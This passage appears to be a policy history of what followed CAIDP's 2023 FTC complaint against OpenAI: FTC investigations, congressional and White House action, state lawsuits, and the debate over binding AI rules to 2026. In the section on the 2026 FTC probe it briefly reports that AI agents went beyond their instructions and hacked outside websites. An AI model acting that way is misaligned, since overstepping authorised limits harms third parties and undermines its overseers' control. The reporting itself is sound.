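By 2026 many researchers expected outside assessors to do much more than OpenAI had allowed in 2023. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defined an audit as rigorous checking of developers' safety and security claims by outsiders with deep access to non-public information, and noted that developers could still heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little consensus on how to conduct such assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026)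 reported that the heads of leading AI companies had committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's. The remedies CAIDP sought were in line with this later work, but an order to obtain "independent assessment" would have meant little until the FTC defined the term.

### Reactions to the filing

OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment from Gizmodo or Fortune (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*). The FTC confirmed to Gizmodo that it had received the complaint but would not comment on it.

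OpenAI might have defended itself by citing its six months of safety work before the launch and its reported finding that GPT-4 responded to requests for prohibited content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. CAIDP's best answer would have been that OpenAI released the model despite calling its safeguards "limited" and "brittle" in its own documents.

O'Melveny found it noteworthy that CAIDP accused OpenAI of secrecy while quoting its reports so extensively. A practical objection is that if the FTC used a company's published warnings against it, other developers might publish less. CAIDP could reply that this is a reason to require independent assessment, so that the public does not have to depend on a company's candour.

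O'Melveny also objected that competition policy normally favours faster innovation, and that companies that agreed among themselves to slow their releases might be restricting output unlawfully. That argument is weaker against the complaint, because CAIDP wanted a regulator to impose the delay. The firm's other objection was that a pause might help China overtake the United States. That concern applies more to the open letter's pause on training, since OpenAI could have continued its research under a sales ban, though it would have lost revenue while its competitors went on selling.

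The best-known criticism that week targeted the open letter. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Meyer called pro-Big Tech, wrote that "Skynet is not on the horizon", referring to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. The complaint was less open to this criticism because most of it concerned problems such as bias, fraud and privacy. But CAIDP had praised the open letter, and its complaint included a passage on existential risk, while conceding that such risk was outside the FTC's legal authority. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought hype about AI distracted people from the technology's dependence on a handful of firms. CAIDP quoted her in its complaint.

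On the day CAIDP filed, BEUC, a federation of 46 consumer groups from 32 countries, called on European and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act, but Ursula Pachl, BEUC's deputy director general, said consumers could not wait years for it to take effect. BEUC hoped product safety, data protection and consumer protection authorities would all act under existing law, much as CAIDP hoped the FTC would.

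Niko Härting, a technology lawyer in Berlin, told Meyer there was "no chance" that EU-level regulators would act while the negotiations continued. The next day, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop collecting Italian users' data, saying that the company lacked a legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages.

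## What the FTC, Congress and the White House did next

Italy's regulator acted against OpenAI within a day, but CAIDP at first heard nothing from the FTC. In a public appeal to the agency, which CAIDP reproduces on its case page, a speaker for the group said it had "not even received an acknowledgement" and asked whether an investigation was open. The FTC had, however, confirmed to Gizmodo that it had the complaint. The speaker pointed out that the FTC had announced its investigation of Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. But the agency normally keeps investigations confidential, so its silence did not rule one out.

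CAIDP had more reason to expect an answer about new rules than about an investigation of OpenAI. Until 2021 the FTC did not have to respond to public petitions for new rules, and that September it changed its procedures to make such petitions easier. The change did not cover requests to investigate a company.

### The 2023 investigation of OpenAI

CAIDP sent the FTC a supplement with new evidence on 10 July 2023. Three days later, *The Washington Post* reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and published the civil investigative demand the agency had sent. An FTC spokesperson had no comment, according to Fortune (2023). The demand was 20 pages long, with 49 questions and requests for 17 categories of documents, according to the law firm Foley. Its two subjects, quoted by another law firm, Mintz (2023), were OpenAI's privacy and data security practices and "risks of harm to consumers,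 including reputational harm".

Much of the FTC's inquiry overlapped with CAIDP's allegations. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), the FTC asked how OpenAI developed and trained its models and assessed their risks. CAIDP had accused the company of keeping such details secret. The FTC also wanted records of a fault in March, also cited by CAIDP, that had exposed users' chat histories and some payment information. OpenAI said the number of people affected was "extremely low".

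The FTC's interest in false answers was narrower than CAIDP's. The agency asked OpenAI to describe every complaint it had received about false or disparaging statements about people. Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) put personal reputations first in its account of the case. If ChatGPT wrongly told an employer that a job applicant had a fraud conviction, for example, the applicant could be harmed without ever using it. CAIDP had concentrated on bias, privacy, public safety and users who believed false answers, and reputation was not one of its main headings.

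The FTC also asked what OpenAI told its customers, a subject CAIDP had largely neglected. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit found this focus striking. OpenAI had to hand over its advertisements and public statements about accuracy, its disclosures of limitations and risks, and any research on how well consumers understood its products. These records would matter to a ChatGPT Plus subscriber who lost money after a wrong answer about a retirement account, because they might show whether OpenAI knew that people overlooked its warnings.

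In November CAIDP said the FTC had opened "the investigation CAIDP requested" and that the demand closely tracked its own concerns. The documents raise many of the same issues, but that doesn't show that one led to the other. LexBlog noted that the investigation came soon after the July supplement, and also after several class actions accusing OpenAI of violating privacy and intellectual property rights. Members of the public had also complained to the FTC, and OpenAI had disclosed the March fault itself. The July supplement is an unlikely cause, since FTC staff could hardly have drafted 49 questions in three days. The original complaint is a more likely cause because it reached the agency 15 weeks earlier, but the FTC did not say what had prompted it to act. CAIDP had also asked for a halt to GPT releases, which a civil investigative demand cannot impose.

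CAIDP's 37-page second supplement, dated 14 November 2023, described enforcement by agencies abroad, new problems with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's alleged failure to keep its commitments. In an accompanying letter to Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, CAIDP quoted a passage from Biden's new executive order on AI that promised to enforce existing consumer protection laws. Khan was also under pressure not to act. A letter of 11 September, on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), objected that the FTC intended to police AI "despite receiving no explicit statutory authorization". That objection is weak against a deception case, because Section 5 applies to commerce in general, but stronger against the industry-wide standards CAIDP wanted the FTC to write.

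No outcome of the 2023 investigation was public by December 2026.

### The FTC from 2025 to 2026

The change of administration put the investigation in doubt. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump White House told the FTC to review every investigation begun under Biden, so that none would "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the instruction could have profound implications, depending on how far the FTC pursued it. The instruction covered the OpenAI investigation, but the FTC did not announce whether it had dropped, narrowed or continued it.

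The White House also told the FTC to review its past orders. On 22 December 2025 the agency cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company selling an AI writing assistant, in what the legal blog Inside Privacy called the first FTC action to implement the plan. The FTC had accused Rytr of offering a tool that could generate large numbers of fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024 and now chaired the agency, had written that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and paper. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the original complaint had not adequately alleged that the tool injured anyone or was likely to, and had not shown that any harm outweighed the benefits.

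This reasoning would make CAIDP's complaint harder to win, since CAIDP had neither identified an injured customer nor compared the harms with the benefits. The pencil comparison is less of a problem, because Rytr's customers would have been the ones deceiving people, whereas GPT-4 itself gave the subscriber the wrong answer about the retirement account. The commissioners also said they would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, which might cover an exaggerated exam result.

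In September 2025, before the Rytr decision, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. It voted 3–0 to order seven companies to explain how they limited harm to children, informed parents, enforced age restrictions and used what people told the chatbots. OpenAI, one of the seven, promised to engage constructively, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). Another was Snap, whose chatbot CAIDP had used as an example in 2023. The FTC used its power to conduct studies, which does not require it to suspect a company of breaking the law.

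On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over possible dangers to consumers. The companies had disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked outside websites, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates the investigation's start to the summer of 2026, so it appears to be new rather than a revival of the 2023 case.

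The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic, then preparing to sell shares to the public, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

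By then, Ferguson had said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, which is close to what CAIDP argued in 2023. However, many of the incidents involved unreleased models in testing. To use these incidents in a Section 5 case, the FTC would have to show how they injured consumers or how the companies misled customers about safety.

As far as the public record shows, the FTC had not granted any of the six remedies CAIDP sought by December 2026. In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs, told AI companies to notify the government of incidents immediately. This was the nearest equivalent to the public incident-reporting system CAIDP wanted, but it gave consumers nowhere to report a harmful answer. OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns in September 2026, but this was the company's own decision, according to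 *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### What became of Hickok's requests

Hickok's requests to Congress had mixed results. The government did the most on requests that concerned its own agencies and the least on those that would have required Congress to impose duties on companies.

| Request in March 2023 | What was done | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
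| More hearings | Congress held many, including one in May 2023 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | Met |
| Budget office rules on federal agencies' use of AI | Memorandum in March 2024, replaced in April 2025 | Met, but private companies' own use of AI is outside the rules |
| A law on algorithmic transparency and bias | Members introduced several bills | No general federal law |
| Accountability for technology companies | Voluntary pledges and a few narrow laws | No general federal law |
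| A new agency, starting from Lieu's proposal | Lieu introduced a bill for an advisory commission in June 2023 | The bill failed, and there is no federal AI regulator |
| Hearing experts on an Algorithmic Safety Bureau | The Commerce Department set up an AI testing institute instead | The institute survives under another name, without power to license models |
| Expertise in government | Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers | Partly met |
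| Wider access to research capacity | The National Science Foundation began a pilot of shared computing and data in January 2024 | Partly met |

The budget office's 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, came a year after Hickok complained about the delay. It required federal agencies to assess and test AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that did not comply. The Trump administration's replacement, M-25-21, kept the requirements for testing, human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" uses, but dropped specific duties to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. These rules therefore give some protection to people whom screening software rejects for federal jobs, but not to applicants to private companies.

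Lieu's bill, the National AI Commission Act, had a Republican co-sponsor, Ken Buck. It would have created a 20-member commission to recommend how to regulate AI, so regulating companies would still have required another law. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act was closer to the law Hickok wanted. The version that Ron Wyden, Cory Booker and Yvette Clarke introduced in September 2023 would have required large companies to assess the effects of software they used for important decisions, such as those about jobs, credit and housing, and report to the FTC. The bill settled some questions Hickok had left open, including who would receive the information and enforce the duty. It also expired, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove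 intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest thing to a binding federal rule for AI developers. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies training the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute, a testing body founded in the same period, continued after the order was revoked. It had access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, through voluntary agreements with the companies. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

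The White House still preferred voluntary testing in 2026. In August it completed a framework under which the government would ask developers of certain models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days' access before release. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framework exempts models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and that the executive order behind it rules out a licensing requirement. The administration reportedly does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders would have trouble checking whether a company had followed it.

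The government had nevertheless shown that it could take a model off the market. A Commerce Department directive had forced Anthropic to pull two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline, which went further than anything the FTC had publicly done to OpenAI after CAIDP's complaint. Five Democratic senators complained about the directive in August, saying such actions raised serious concerns about process and transparency. A statute could set out in advance when the government may stop a product and how the company can object.

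In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. This did not defeat the bills, but it left companies without the binding safeguards that the bills' supporters wanted. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Lau and colleagues reported that the companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The promise of outside auditors resembles CAIDP's request for independent assessment and covers more companies. But the accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law simply by dismissing its auditors.

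### The states and the courts

State officials and private groups have revived CAIDP's idea of using consumer protection law against AI developers. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026 over alleged harms and national security concerns (Digital Policy Alert, *Florida Attorney General investigation into OpenAI over alleged harms*, 2026). By June a coalition of state attorneys general was also asking the company for information on a wide range of topics, and OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). In September Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. On 14 October a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

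On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they are using California's laws against unfair business practices to try to block further development of the most advanced models.

Unlike CAIDP, these plaintiffs can take their claims to court. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so CAIDP could only ask the agency to act. A state can sue on its own authority, and California lets private plaintiffs sue over unfair practices and seek an injunction. Private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property, which is hard for a nonprofit that has not bought anything. California's Supreme Court eased this requirement in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, ruling that an organisation may count resources it spent countering the practice.

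The new cases are also more ambitious, since Florida and the nonprofits object to development itself, while CAIDP wanted to halt only commercial releases. The nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, much as CAIDP cited OpenAI's system card. Consumer law applies less easily to warnings of a future catastrophe than to a false claim about a product on sale, and CAIDP had conceded that existential risk was beyond the FTC's authority. The attorneys general who sued in October made a more conventional argument, accusing OpenAI of misleading people about a chatbot already in use.

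California also passed laws in September 2026 that partly meet Hickok and CAIDP's requests. One sets up a system for certifying independent evaluators of AI, and another creates a register of AI auditors. A third, the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire workers. It would help a worker selected for dismissal by software more than it would help Hickok's job applicant.

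### The argument over binding federal rules

In December 2025, CAIDP's case page still carried its original demand that the FTC order OpenAI to stop releasing GPT models until safeguards were in place, based on the agency's own guidance and emerging norms for governing AI. By then the White House had told the FTC to avoid burdening AI innovation, which made such an order much less likely than in 2023.

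Opponents of binding rules argue that the rules would do the public more harm than good. Daniel Castro, who had mocked the open letter in 2023, made this argument in November 2026 in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*. He warned that populists in both parties might unite behind development pauses, bans on building data centres and expansive regulation, which together could constrain American companies and limit AI's economic benefits. He wanted Congress to fund safety research, support the federal standards centre and speed up the use of AI in health care, education and transport.

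Most of the harms Castro described would come from pauses and bans. They are a good reason to be wary of the halt on GPT that CAIDP sought, but a weaker reason to reject the law Hickok requested, since a company can explain why its software turned down a job applicant and still sell the software. Castro accepted that there should be "sensible safeguards" and that some of the populists' proposals might address legitimate concerns.

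His colleagues have also opposed giving the government more power to stop AI systems. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) criticizes a proposal that companies be able to shut down their services at the government's request. In the center's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Castro responded to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and warned that people building advanced AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030.

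Whether voluntary restraint is enough depends partly on how companies behave when safety conflicts with their schedules. OpenAI's record in September 2026 is mixed. It paused training of its most capable models and then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, though no statute required it to do either. But on the day its leaders signed the accord, *The New York Times* reported that staff had warned of lax supervision during model tests and that executives had dismissed the warnings to protect the release schedule.

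Voluntary restraint carries its own legal risk. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down, four paying subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action accusing both companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI, of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. The law firm O'Melveny had raised this possibility in 2023. A law requiring the same slowdown would largely remove the risk, because companies would not need to agree among themselves.
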